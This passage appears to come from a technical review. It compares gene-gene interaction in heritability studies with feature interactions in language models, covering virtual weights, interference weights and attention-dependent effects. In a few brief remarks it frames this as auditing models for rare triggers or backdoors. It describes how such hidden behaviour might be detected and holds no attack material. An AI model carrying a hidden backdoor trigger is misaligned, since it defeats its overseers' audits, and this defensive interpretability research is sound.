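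The 71 variants linked to Crohn's disease at the time explained 21.5% of its estimated heritability. Zuk and colleagues calculated that interactions would account for 80% of the rest if the disease depended on three limiting pathways, and that detecting those interactions might take around 500,000 people. The calculation shows that the data were compatible with large interactions, but it isn't evidence that Crohn's disease has three limiting pathways.

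Whole-genome sequencing has since narrowed the question for some traits. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* compares twin estimates of heritability with additive estimates from sequencing. For height they nearly agree, at about 0.8 and 0.7. For body mass index they are about 0.7 and 0.3, and the paper suggests that this gap may reflect substantial non-additive effects. The gap would also appear if identical twins had more similar environments than fraternal twins, so interactions may not be the cause.

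Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*, question the allele frequencies that Hill and colleagues used. Because selection acts on average effects, a variant that is beneficial on average spreads until everyone has it, or until the changing frequencies bring its average effect to zero. Either way, the additive variance disappears, and any remaining variance comes from interaction. Hemani and colleagues simulated 56 ways in which two sites could determine a trait under selection, 51 of them epistatic, and found that most of the variance that lasted was non-additive. This held even when they used a search algorithm to design mechanisms that would preserve as much additive variance as possible.

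The argument applies only to traits that affect survival or reproduction, and even for those traits the data do not fully support it. Hill and colleagues point to traits such as litter size in pigs, which are closely tied to fitness, yet at least half of their genetic variance appears to be additive.

Hemani and colleagues also identify a bias in how geneticists measure the variance, which makes traits look more additive than they are. Most studies observe markers, which are nearby variants that people tend to inherit together with the causal ones, rather than the causal variants themselves. If the squared correlation between each marker and its causal variant is r², the markers capture a fraction r² of the additive variance but only r⁴ of the variance from pairwise interactions. At r² = 0.7, a study would detect 70% of the additive variance but only 49% of the interaction variance.

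### Crosses in model organisms

Laboratory crosses avoid many of these problems because researchers control both the environment and the allele frequencies, and in these crosses they find plenty of interaction. Zuk and colleagues cite a study that replaced one chromosome at a time in mice and rats with the corresponding chromosome from another strain. For dozens of traits, the sum of the separate effects exceeded the effect of the whole donor genome by a median factor of eight. They also cite a study of gene activity in a yeast cross, where the two sites with the strongest influence on a gene's activity interacted in 67% of cases.

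The variance in such crosses can still be mostly additive. A 2013 study by Bloom and colleagues measured 46 traits in the offspring of two yeast strains. They detected interactions for 24 of the traits, but most explained only a small part of the gap between total and additive heritability (*Where's the heritability?*, The Molecular Ecologist, 2013). Rare alleles cannot explain the rest of the gap, because a cross between two strains has none. Bloom and colleagues suspected that their study lacked the power to find weaker interactions, or ones involving more than two sites.

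The rodent and yeast results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Replacing a single chromosome measures its effect against one reference genotype, and the effect may be large because the rest of the genome is unchanged. A cross mixes the genetic backgrounds, and the regression averages each variant's effect over them. Even when two variants have an effect only together, and each has a frequency of 0.5, additive effects account for 67% of the genetic variance they produce.

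*Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (Cromie, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger yeast experiment, which crossed eight founder strains and measured the growth of 9,344 descendants in ten conditions. In each condition, 19 to 49 regions of the genome were linked to growth, and together they explained 61% to 100% of the additive heritability. But on cadmium and on galactose, variants at a few sites divided the strains into groups, and different genes affected growth in each group. On galactose, one of these sites interacted with a gene that regulates the use of that sugar. An additive model averages each variant's effect across the groups, so it may not describe any of them well.

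*Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance* reports a similar result in a wild plant, the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*. A variant's average effect depended strongly on the genotypes at other sites. The paper infers that average effects will keep shifting as selection changes the frequencies of variants across the genome.

### Current estimates from human biobanks

The most informative human data now come from biobanks, which hold genetic and health records for hundreds of thousands of volunteers. *Estimation of non-additive genetic variance in human complex traits* (Hivert, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70 traits in 254,679 unrelated people from the UK Biobank. On average, additive effects of common variants explained about 21% of the variance in a trait, and dominance explained 0.1%. Interactions between pairs of sites explained about 6%, but this estimate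 was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

That is a weak basis for ruling out interactions. If the 6% were correct, interactions would make up about a fifth of the genetic variance from common variants. The method has difficulty measuring them because it compares how similar people's traits are with how similar their genomes are, and unrelated people differ only slightly in relatedness. For pairwise interactions, it uses the square of relatedness, which is already a tiny number. In simulations with the same participants, estimates of the interaction share varied about 20 times as much as estimates of the additive share. Hivert and colleagues conclude that a precise estimate would require many millions of people.

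The dominance result is much firmer, and it differs sharply from results in animals. *Dominance is common in mammals and is associated with trans-acting gene expression* reports that dominance makes up, on average, about a quarter of the genetic variance in populations bred from crosses of pigs, rats and mice. That average covers only the 425 of 584 traits in which dominance explained more than 5% of the variance, so it overstates the typical share. We would also expect some difference because crosses have more alleles at intermediate frequencies.

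Researchers can gain statistical power by testing whether a variant interacts with the rest of the genome as a whole, instead of testing every pair of variants. Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues (2025), in *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals*, did this for 53 traits in 291,273 people. They tested 15,601 variants that had a detectable average effect and found 16 cases, across 12 traits, in which the variant's effect depended on the person's genetic background. All five cases that they could check in a separate American database replicated. Each interaction explained between 0.3% and 1.4% of the variance in its trait, on average about 12 times as much as the variant's own additive effect.

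Sixteen may be an undercount, because the significance threshold was strict and the study started from variants with an average effect, which excludes those whose effects cancel across genetic backgrounds. The interactions also seem to be spread over many partners, each contributing little. For one liver enzyme, a well-studied variant appeared to interact with two specific partners. Those two pairs accounted for less than 1% of the variance from the variant's interactions with the whole genome, so a search for strong pairs would have missed nearly all of it.

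Other recent searches give different counts, partly because they look for different things. *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank* (Ferreira, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether variants interact with groups of other variants that affect the same trait, and found 144 interactions affecting 52 of 97 traits. *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale* looked for non-additive effects of rare, damaging variants within single genes, and found 11 such effects across 55 traits in 395,517 people. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* makes the boldest claim, reporting that interactions contribute to the heritability of all 25 traits examined in the UK Biobank and 23 of 25 in BioBank Japan.

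These findings also depend on how researchers measure the traits. *Optimizing phenotype scale improves genetic analyses in large-scale biobanks* warns that tests for non-additive effects can be highly sensitive to the scale. The same problem arises when an analyst switches from logits to probabilities. Fu and colleagues converted every trait to ranks and then mapped the ranks onto a bell curve, so the original units could not affect their results, but this is also a choice of scale. The biobank evidence makes it hard to maintain that interactions are absent in humans, but how much variance they explain in total is still unknown.

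### Using the same predictor in another population

The two sides agree more than they appear to, because both see practical value in additive variance. Hill and colleagues recommend that breeders continue to select on additive variation, and Huang and Mackay call additive variance a foundation for predicting how relatives resemble each other and how a population will respond to selection. These uses don't require knowing the mechanism. But Mackay and Moore point out that assessing an individual patient requires knowing the effect of that patient's own combination of variants, and the population average may be a poor guide to it.

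The average can also fail for an entire new population. Suppose a researcher fits an additive predictor to the "both present" trait where each variant has a frequency of 0.9, then applies it where each has a frequency of 0.1. People with neither variant, for whom it predicts −0.81 instead of 0, were 1% of the first population and are 81% of the second. The predictions are far less accurate in the second population than guessing its average for everyone. Even if the researcher recalibrates the predictor on the second population, it can explain at most 18% of the variance there, compared with 95% in the first.

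Real predictors of this kind, called polygenic scores, add up a person's variants after weighting each by its estimated average effect. In *Open problems in human trait genetics*, Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial (2022) list transfer between populations as an unsolved problem, because scores developed in one setting generally do not work well in another. Most of the data come from people of European ancestry, so the scores are least reliable for most of the world's population. Interactions are only one possible cause of this poor transfer, and differences in environment are another. A marker may also follow the causal variant closely in one population and loosely in another, which would make a score less accurate even if every gene acted additively.

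Poor transfer between populations therefore does not prove that genes interact, although interactions would make it more likely. Mackay and Moore argue that geneticists may wrongly discard a real association because it fails to replicate in a population with different allele frequencies. Hill and colleagues, despite their confidence in additive variance, also warn that a variant's average effect may vary widely between populations if epistatic effects are real. For a language model, a new set of prompts is like a new population, and an auditor looking for a rare trigger cares about prompts that were almost absent from the old set.

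## What can be read directly from weights, and when do large weights mislead?

A model's weights stay the same whatever the prompt, so a connection read directly from them also exists on prompts that nobody tested. Researchers have read some connections this way, but the weights also contain many connections that do nothing useful, and some of these are very large.

### A fixed weight times a changing activation

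Take two transcoder features at the same token position, *s* in an earlier layer and *t* in a later one. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when it is active. The activation of *t* is

aₜ = ReLU(eₜ · x + bₜ)

where x is the residual stream that reaches *t*, eₜ is the encoder vector of *t*, bₜ is a constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Since x is a running sum, one of its terms is aₛdₛ, the decoder vector of *s* scaled by its activation. The contribution of *s* to the input of *t* is therefore

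eₜ · (aₛdₛ) = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ) = aₛ × V

Dunefsky and colleagues separate the prompt-dependent activation aₛ from the fixed virtual weight V. Multiplying the matrix of encoder vectors by the matrix of decoder vectors gives the virtual weights for all pairs of features in two layers at once. If the connection runs through an attention head, the head's OV matrix goes between these two matrices. The contribution on a given prompt then also scales with the head's attention to the source position.

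With sparse autoencoders on either side of an MLP layer, the effect of a feature before the layer on a feature after it is not a fixed number like V, because the effect passes through the layer's neurons, and which neurons are on depends on the whole input. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the neurons with features whose outputs are added together.

The formula still has limits. If the total input to *t* is below zero, *t* stays off and the contribution of *s* has no effect. The transcoder also only approximates the MLP layer. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer by a factor that depends on the prompt, so V gives the contribution only up to that factor.

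### Where the fixed part is enough

The simplest use of virtual weights is to take the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding, which shows how much that token would directly excite the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues did this, without any example text, for a first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters). The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

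They also tried to work out what randomly chosen features in a later layer respond to, without reading any text that activated them. In one case the connections led back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and they guessed correctly that the feature fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The analysis still depended on inputs, because they used activations from prompts whose words they had hidden to choose which of the many connections to follow.

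*Circuit Insights* automates this kind of reading with a method called WeightLens. For each transcoder feature, WeightLens collects the tokens whose direct weights are statistical outliers. It adds the tokens that describe any earlier feature with an unusually strong connection to this one. It then runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. WeightLens needs no corpus and no second language model to write the descriptions, but it is not strictly input-free because the last step uses a forward pass.

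WeightLens found a description that passed this check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features respond to specific contexts. On Gemma, the descriptions were about as good as those from methods that examine activating texts, or better, except on purity, which measures whether a feature fires only on what its description covers. A feature that fires reliably on a token in isolation can also fire in contexts that the weight analysis missed.

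Even for a feature that responds to a single word, the largest weights can point to the wrong tokens. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma fires on forms of the word "all", but its strongest direct connections are to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The useful connection comes from a layer-18 feature whose strongest tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". WeightLens tests each candidate token on its own and discards those that don't activate the feature. This removes the three wrong tokens, but it can also remove relevant ones. For example, a layer-3 feature fires on plotting code and has a strong connection from a feature for words like "plots", but WeightLens discards "plots" because the word alone does not activate the layer-3 feature.

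For features that depend on context, *Circuit Insights* offers a second method, CircuitLens, which repeats per-prompt analysis over a corpus. It samples 100 texts that activate a feature, traces which earlier tokens contributed through attention heads, and blanks out the rest. It then groups the texts by which parts of the model contributed, and a language model describes each group. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma had no clear pattern in its activating words, but the blanked texts showed that it fires on references to particular things, marked by words such as "the", "this" or "former". Features in the first layer averaged 1.05 groups each, while those in layer 7 averaged 4.5, so one feature can have several causes.

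Weights can also reveal structure in much larger models when the subject is narrow. Anthropic's circuit-tracing team examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" and for "7 plus 8" both had strong virtual weights to features that promote answers ending in 5. In the same model, the features for harmful requests had inputs from features for many specific kinds of harm. But the team chose which addition features to examine by running 10,000 addition prompts and selecting features that were active on at least ten of them, so the choice depended on data even though the weights between those features were fixed.

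Outside such cases, the team found most global connections hard to understand. One reason is that a direct virtual weight leaves out all the information that attention carries between positions, and the other is interference.

### Why superposition creates false connections

Suppose a model passes five features through two dimensions, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon, and then reads them back using the same five directions. The only task is to copy each feature. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to the others with a weight of 0. The virtual weights are the dot products of the directions:

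| Connection from a feature to | Ideal weight | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1 | 1 |
| Each of its two nearest neighbours | 0 | 0.31 |
| Each of the two farther features | 0 | −0.81 |

Of the 25 connections, 20 are interference weights. They do little harm if the features are rarely active together. The ReLU removes the effect of a −0.81 weight on a feature that is already off, and a small negative constant can cancel the effect of a 0.31 weight. But someone who saw the virtual weights without knowing the task might conclude that the model had learned to use some features to suppress others.

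In one experiment in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, starting from different random seeds. The weights for the real task were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Retraining with a different seed is therefore a possible test for interference, but it is impractical for a large language model.

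In that experiment the real weights were mostly larger than the interference weights, so a size cutoff would have separated them fairly well. When Olah and colleagues replaced the copying task with a more complicated random one, using 128 features and 16 dimensions, the two groups overlapped. The researchers had seen the same overlap in an earlier language model, in a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text.

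They consider two definitions of interference. One is the difference between the weight a model has and the weight it would have if its features did not need to share dimensions. Under the other, a weight is interference if deleting it lowers the model's loss or leaves it unchanged. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply. With ten million features there are 10¹⁴ pairs, and the second definition requires a separate test for each.

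Interference weights are real connections in the network, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. It is therefore an open question whether an auditor can ignore them. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably mostly ignore them, but they are not fully convinced, and they describe all of their results as preliminary.

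### A one-layer model with every connection written out

The most direct evidence from a trained language model comes from Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their transformer has one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They left out the usual rescaling of the residual stream, so every virtual weight is an exact product of matrices. They also trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to stand in for the MLP layer. An input is one of 5,120 items, either a token or one of 1,024 positions in the text. Writing out every connection gives six families of virtual weights:

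| Connection | Calculation | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit through an attention head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature through an attention head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, for attention scores (QK) | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

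The model has about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times its number of parameters. The virtual weights contain no more information than the original matrices, so they can't all be independent. Each parameter contributes to many virtual weights, so no one can delete a single virtual weight by editing the original parameters. The deletions in this study take place in the expanded version of the model.

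Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. They estimate it with Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes. For a weight w that runs to the logit of token j, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

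where s is the activation of the source, pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j, and E is an average over a corpus. A large w is not enough. The source must also be active at times when token j is a plausible continuation. Consider a weight to a token with a probability of one in a million, and another weight half its size to a token with a probability of 20%. If their sources are equally active, the larger weight is about 40,000 times less effective.

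A weight's helpfulness is how much deleting it raises the model's loss on average. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it makes them worse. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether the average is positive or negative.

The word "ACETYLCHOLINE" shows the difference between a weight's size and its usefulness. After "ACETYLCHOL" and "IN", the model has to predict "E". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only take probability away from the right answer. It is also about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model push the probability of "utions" down. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible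 capital-letter endings.

This example needs no transcoder because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so poorly chosen features cannot explain it. Some large weights are very helpful, such as the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text, which go to Chinese punctuation and fragments of Chinese characters. But the largest weights from a feature that responds to the ends of French words go to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

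A feature that fires on line breaks in computer code is harder to read from its weights. Position in the text has little net effect on the feature, even though its largest positive input weights come from position, because position also affects it through attention and the two effects almost cancel. The weight from the line-break token itself is small and positive, while the weights from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. Turner and colleagues found that the feature gets most of the input it needs through attention to earlier code tokens such as "public". Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this input, but the negative weights stop the feature from firing on the other whitespace. Sorting by effectiveness drew attention to those negative weights, but the researchers needed activations from 271 texts to work out what they did.

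### How much of the model is interference?

Turner and colleagues tested the effectiveness score by deleting virtual weights, starting with the least effective. Deleting 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (natural-logarithm units), and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. A rise of 0.01 nats means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about 1% on a geometric average. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss much more at every level of pruning.

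This is good evidence that most virtual weights matter little on ordinary text. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviour such as a backdoor, because the same average of 0.01 nats per token could come from a loss of 5 nats on one token in 500.

The most effective weights are nearly always helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each of the six families was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training corrects large mistakes because they raise the loss substantially, but it puts little pressure on small ones. Helpful and harmful weights are mixed at moderate effectiveness, so no cutoff separates them cleanly.

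Removing interference still leaves a complicated model. In a larger sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Some of these may have looked helpful by chance, but even the statistically clear cases correspond to tens of millions of weights across the whole model. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. But 2.43% is still about 8 million connections, more than the model's 2.9 million parameters. These estimates also add up the effects of deleting one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model, and those effects may be different once other weights are missing.

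Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would make the model much simpler. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that describing the same computation in terms of, say, languages or parts of speech might take far fewer connections. Some methods try to find better units by learning how to split up the parameters themselves.

### The filters need data

Several scores can separate interference from useful connections, and all of them need more than the weights:

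| Score | Formula for a connection from s to t | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | V | Weights and trained transcoders |
| Expected residual attribution (ERA) | V × E[aₛ, counted only when t is active] | Activations over a corpus |
| Target-weighted ERA (TWERA) | V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ] | Activations over a corpus |
| Fisher effectiveness, where t is a logit | ½ V² E[aₛ² pₜ(1 − pₜ)] | Activations and output probabilities over a corpus |
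| Helpfulness | Average rise in loss when V is deleted | Deletion tests over a corpus with known next tokens |

The two coactivation corrections, ERA and TWERA, can make a large difference. When Anthropic's circuit-tracing team listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had no obvious relation to games. Sorting by TWERA instead removed most of these from the top of the list. In a sample of 1,000 features from the team's 18-layer model, many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. This suggests interference, although the features might be active together on other text.

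These corrections can also mislead. Some connections with tiny virtual weights get a high TWERA because their features are so often active together, so the ranking may reflect the corpus more than the weights. TWERA also misses suppression. If *s* always switches *t* off, the two are never active together and the connection scores zero. Fisher effectiveness handles suppression better, because Turner and colleagues calculate whether the target feature would have switched on without the weight.

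Interference is defined by what a weight does on some distribution of text, so even a better formula would depend on data. Turner and colleagues averaged effectiveness over about 537 million tokens and helpfulness over a billion, which makes these scores a form of data-informed weight analysis. An auditor can use the unfiltered virtual weights without the corpus, but a one-layer model has 331 million candidate connections, and size alone does not show which of them matter.

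### Do larger weights do more damage when removed?

The same problem appears in the model's original weights, without a transcoder. *Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) studied 16 text models and 6 DNA models, with up to about 7 billion parameters. These models have gated MLP layers. Each layer computes two sets of weighted sums of its input, applies a nonlinear function to one set, multiplies the two sets element by element, and writes the results to the residual stream through a third matrix. Each row of that matrix controls what the layer writes to one coordinate of the stream. In some models, removing one row, or even a single weight in it, badly damages the output.

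For each row, they calculated two quantities from the weights. They combined the three matrices into

Uₖ = Σᵢ dₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the two input vectors for hidden unit i, and dₖᵢ is the strength with which that unit writes to coordinate k. The norm of Uₖ measures the overall size of this combined operation. Spectral concentration measures how much of it lies in a single direction, from near 0 when it is widely spread to 1 when it is all in one. In each model they chose a row with unusually large activations, set it to zero, and measured the change in the model's loss.

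The effects ranged from a 0.8% fall in loss to a 699% rise. Spectral concentration had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with the damage. The norm had a correlation of 0.44 across all 22 models, but only −0.04 among the ten text models that generate from left to right. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The chosen rows were also all extreme, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

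The norm did help locate the important rows. In 21 of the 22 models, the chosen row had the largest norm in its layer, so someone who knew which layer to examine could have found it without running the model. Removing the five rows with the next-largest norms raised the loss by a median of only 0.11%, but these rows typically had about a fifth of the chosen row's norm, so the test did not compare rows with equal norms. The results support using the norm to pick candidate rows within a layer, but not to predict how much damage removing them would do.

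A row's effect can also depend heavily on the position in the input. In GENERator, a DNA model with 3 billion parameters, removing one row raised the loss from 6.385 to 8.754. Removing the row's contribution at only the first position raised it to 8.722, while removing it everywhere else raised it only to 6.386. The row has the same weights at every position, so reading those weights alone would not reveal that almost all of its effect occurs at the first.

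Tests that remove one row at a time can miss interactions between rows. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing one row of layer 7 raised the loss by 287%, and removing another raised it by 2.2%. Removing both raised it by only 2.1%, so the first row is essential only while the second is present. Tzanakakis and colleagues suspected a bug, but got the same result with separate code. Among the 200 rows with the largest norms in that layer, these two point in the most similar directions, so the weights do show that the pair is unusual. But this similarity does not explain why removing the second row prevents the damage from removing the first, and no explanation is known yet.

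DNABERT-2, another DNA model, shows the opposite pattern. Removing one row of its tenth layer raised the loss by 0.022, and removing another raised it by 0.006. Removing both raised it by 2.040, about 70 times the sum of the separate effects. Testing one row at a time would probably have made both look unimportant.

To find out how much interactions matter beyond this pair, Tzanakakis and colleagues halved the strength of various combinations of ten rows in DNABERT-2. They fitted one formula that gave each row a fixed effect and another that added a term for each of the 45 pairs, then tested both on 20 held-out combinations. The additive formula explained 52% of the variation in loss (R² = 0.517), and the pairwise formula explained 89% (R² = 0.888). When they removed the rows instead of halving them, the figures were 58% and 79%. The pair from the direct test had the largest interaction term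 in both cases. These percentages are rough estimates because they come from 20 combinations in one model, but the pairwise formula also had the smaller average error in all 100 other splits of the data they tried.

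## How does attention make a feature's effect depend on the prompt?

When an attention head carries information from an earlier position, a feature's effect depends on the feature's activation, a fixed virtual weight, and how strongly the head attends to that position. The head sets its attention by comparing the contents of every available position.

### From feature pairs to attention

An attention head first gives each available position a score. For a head that looks from position i to position j, the score is

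Sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

where xᵢ is the residual stream at the position that is looking (the query side), xⱼ is the residual stream at the position it might look at (the key side), and W is the head's QK matrix, including a scaling constant. The formula is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each vector when the other is held constant.

If each residual stream is a sum of features, multiplying out the score gives one term for every pair of features:

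Sᵢⱼ = Σ_q Σ_k a_q a_k (d_qᵀ W d_k)

Here q indexes the features active at position i, k indexes those active at position j, and a and d are their activations and directions. The full expansion also has terms for biases and for whatever the features don't reconstruct. In many models, W also varies with the distance between the two positions.

The part in brackets is a fixed number, like a virtual weight, so an analyst can calculate it in advance. But it contributes to the score only when both features are active, one at each position. Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred active features per position, so a single score can have around 10,000 terms.

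The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of attention:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Sᵢₗ)

The denominator sums over all the positions that i can attend to, so raising one position's score reduces the attention on the others. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

Now take a source feature s at position j and a target feature t in a later layer at position i. One head contributes

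aₛ × (eₜᵀ M dₛ) × Aᵢⱼ

to the input of t, where M is the head's OV matrix and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. Of the three factors, only the OV weight in the middle is fixed. The first depends on what is at position j, and the third depends on the whole context up to position i.

### A worked example

Suppose a source feature has an OV weight that adds 2 to a logit when the head gives the feature's position full attention. The head can attend to only one other position, which contributes nothing to this logit. The source position's share of attention is then 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is its attention score minus the other position's.

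| Score difference Δ | Attention to the source | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| +4 | 98.2% | 1.96 |

The OV weight is the same in every row, but the effect is about 55 times as large in the last row as in the first.

Suppose a query feature at the later position switches the score difference from −4 to +4. Without the source feature, the logit gains nothing, whether or not the query feature is active. It gains 0.04 with the source feature alone and 1.96 with both. The interaction is therefore 1.93, or 98% of the joint effect, so the pair behaves almost exactly like the "both present" rule from genetics. If each feature is independently active on 10% of prompts, additive effects explain 21% of the variance in the logit, compared with 95% if each is active on 90% of prompts.

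A weaker query feature changes the source feature's effect less. If the query feature moves the difference only from −1 to +1, the source feature adds 0.54 without it and 1.46 with it, and the interaction falls to 63% of the joint effect.

Other positions can change the effect even when neither feature changes. If a third position has the same high score as the source, the effect drops from 1.96 to 0.99. If the source scores 4 higher than each of a thousand other positions, instead of one, the effect is 0.10. An auditor who knew the OV weight and the query feature would still need to know what else was in the context.

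### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph is a diagram of how active features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wanted each feature's input to be a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. Attention prevents this, because its effect is a product of quantities that all depend on features. They therefore ran the model once, recorded the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream, and treated both as constants. With the attention weights Aᵢⱼ constant, the contribution of feature s is its activation times a fixed number, and contributions through different heads can be added.

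This works only for the prompt that supplied the attention patterns, and it doesn't show which features produced them. In the worked example, a graph for the prompt with both features would show a contribution of 1.96 from the source feature and none from the query feature, even though removing the query feature would eliminate 98% of the effect.

Ameisen and colleagues found such gaps in their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The graph traced this answer to the earlier word "Sally", which is correct but doesn't explain why the model picked that word over the others. Presumably it did so because "Aunt" came before it. They also asked the model when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on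 and just after the letter B, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. They judged their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

In other cases the graph is useful but incomplete. When the model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" seemed to have little influence on the answer, "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. Freezing attention patterns is still common, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does so to build graphs from transcoder features.

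### Explaining why a head attended

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing part with QK attributions, which are the terms of the double sum above, calculated for one prompt and sorted by size. For each connection in the graph, the paper also calculates head loadings, which measure how much of the connection each head carried. A head loading is the three-factor product above multiplied by the activation of the target feature. The QK attributions of the heads with the largest loadings suggest why those heads attended where they did.

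Features several layers apart can connect through chains of attention heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To calculate the loadings, Kamath and colleagues avoided these chains by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer of attention. But this loses an advantage of transcoders, because connections through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt being studied.

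In the "Aunt Sally" case, Kamath and colleagues found two steps. Some heads first copied information about "Aunt" onto the word "Sally", because a feature for first names on the query side matched a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. At the second "Aunt", other heads then attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test the second step, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where the selected heads used them to calculate attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

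They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending, which would make any one head look less important than it is.

For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads had a general tendency to attend to answers marked by "correct answer" features, which was stronger when the context called for a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues tested this by turning the features down on option B and up on A or C, and report that the results supported the mechanism. They could not fully explain how the model computed these features, because much of the features' input came from parts of the activations that the autoencoders had failed to reconstruct.

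The case closest to the worked example is the French prompt "Le contraire de "petit" est" (the opposite of "small" is), which the model completed with "grand" (big). A few heads carried the connection from "small" to "large", and they attended partly because of "opposite" features on the query side. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model began to predict words close in meaning to "small", such as "faible" (weak). *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found a similar mechanism for the opposite of "large" in a model trained to use sparser attention. In both cases the heads can turn a word into its opposite, and the context determines whether they do.

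Sometimes a feature affects the answer mainly by changing where attention heads attend. Kamath and colleagues asked the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they did not match. When the researchers turned down one "yellow" feature and turned up one "red" feature on the query side, the second group attended to "banana" instead of the first, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

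The difference between these heads also shows in their weights. The eigenvalues of a head's QK matrix roughly indicate whether it attends more to positions that resemble the query or to positions that differ from it. These eigenvalues were mostly positive for the heads that detect matches and mostly negative for those that detect clashes. An analyst could calculate them without a prompt, though Kamath and colleagues already knew from prompts which heads to examine.

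Their method explains attention scores, but not how much of a head's attention each position receives. A head may attend to a position because that position's score is high or because the other positions' scores are low, and researchers still have to look for important negative contributions by hand. They also label each head by its role on the prompt being studied, and expect the same head to do other things on other prompts.

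### Scoring interactions beyond one prompt

A model has far too many possible feature pairs for anyone to inspect them all. With 4,096 features, one head has 16.8 million QK pairs and as many OV connections. Any QK pair could in principle switch any OV connection on or off, so that head alone has about 3 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Inspecting pairs is practical only if a few matter much more than the rest.

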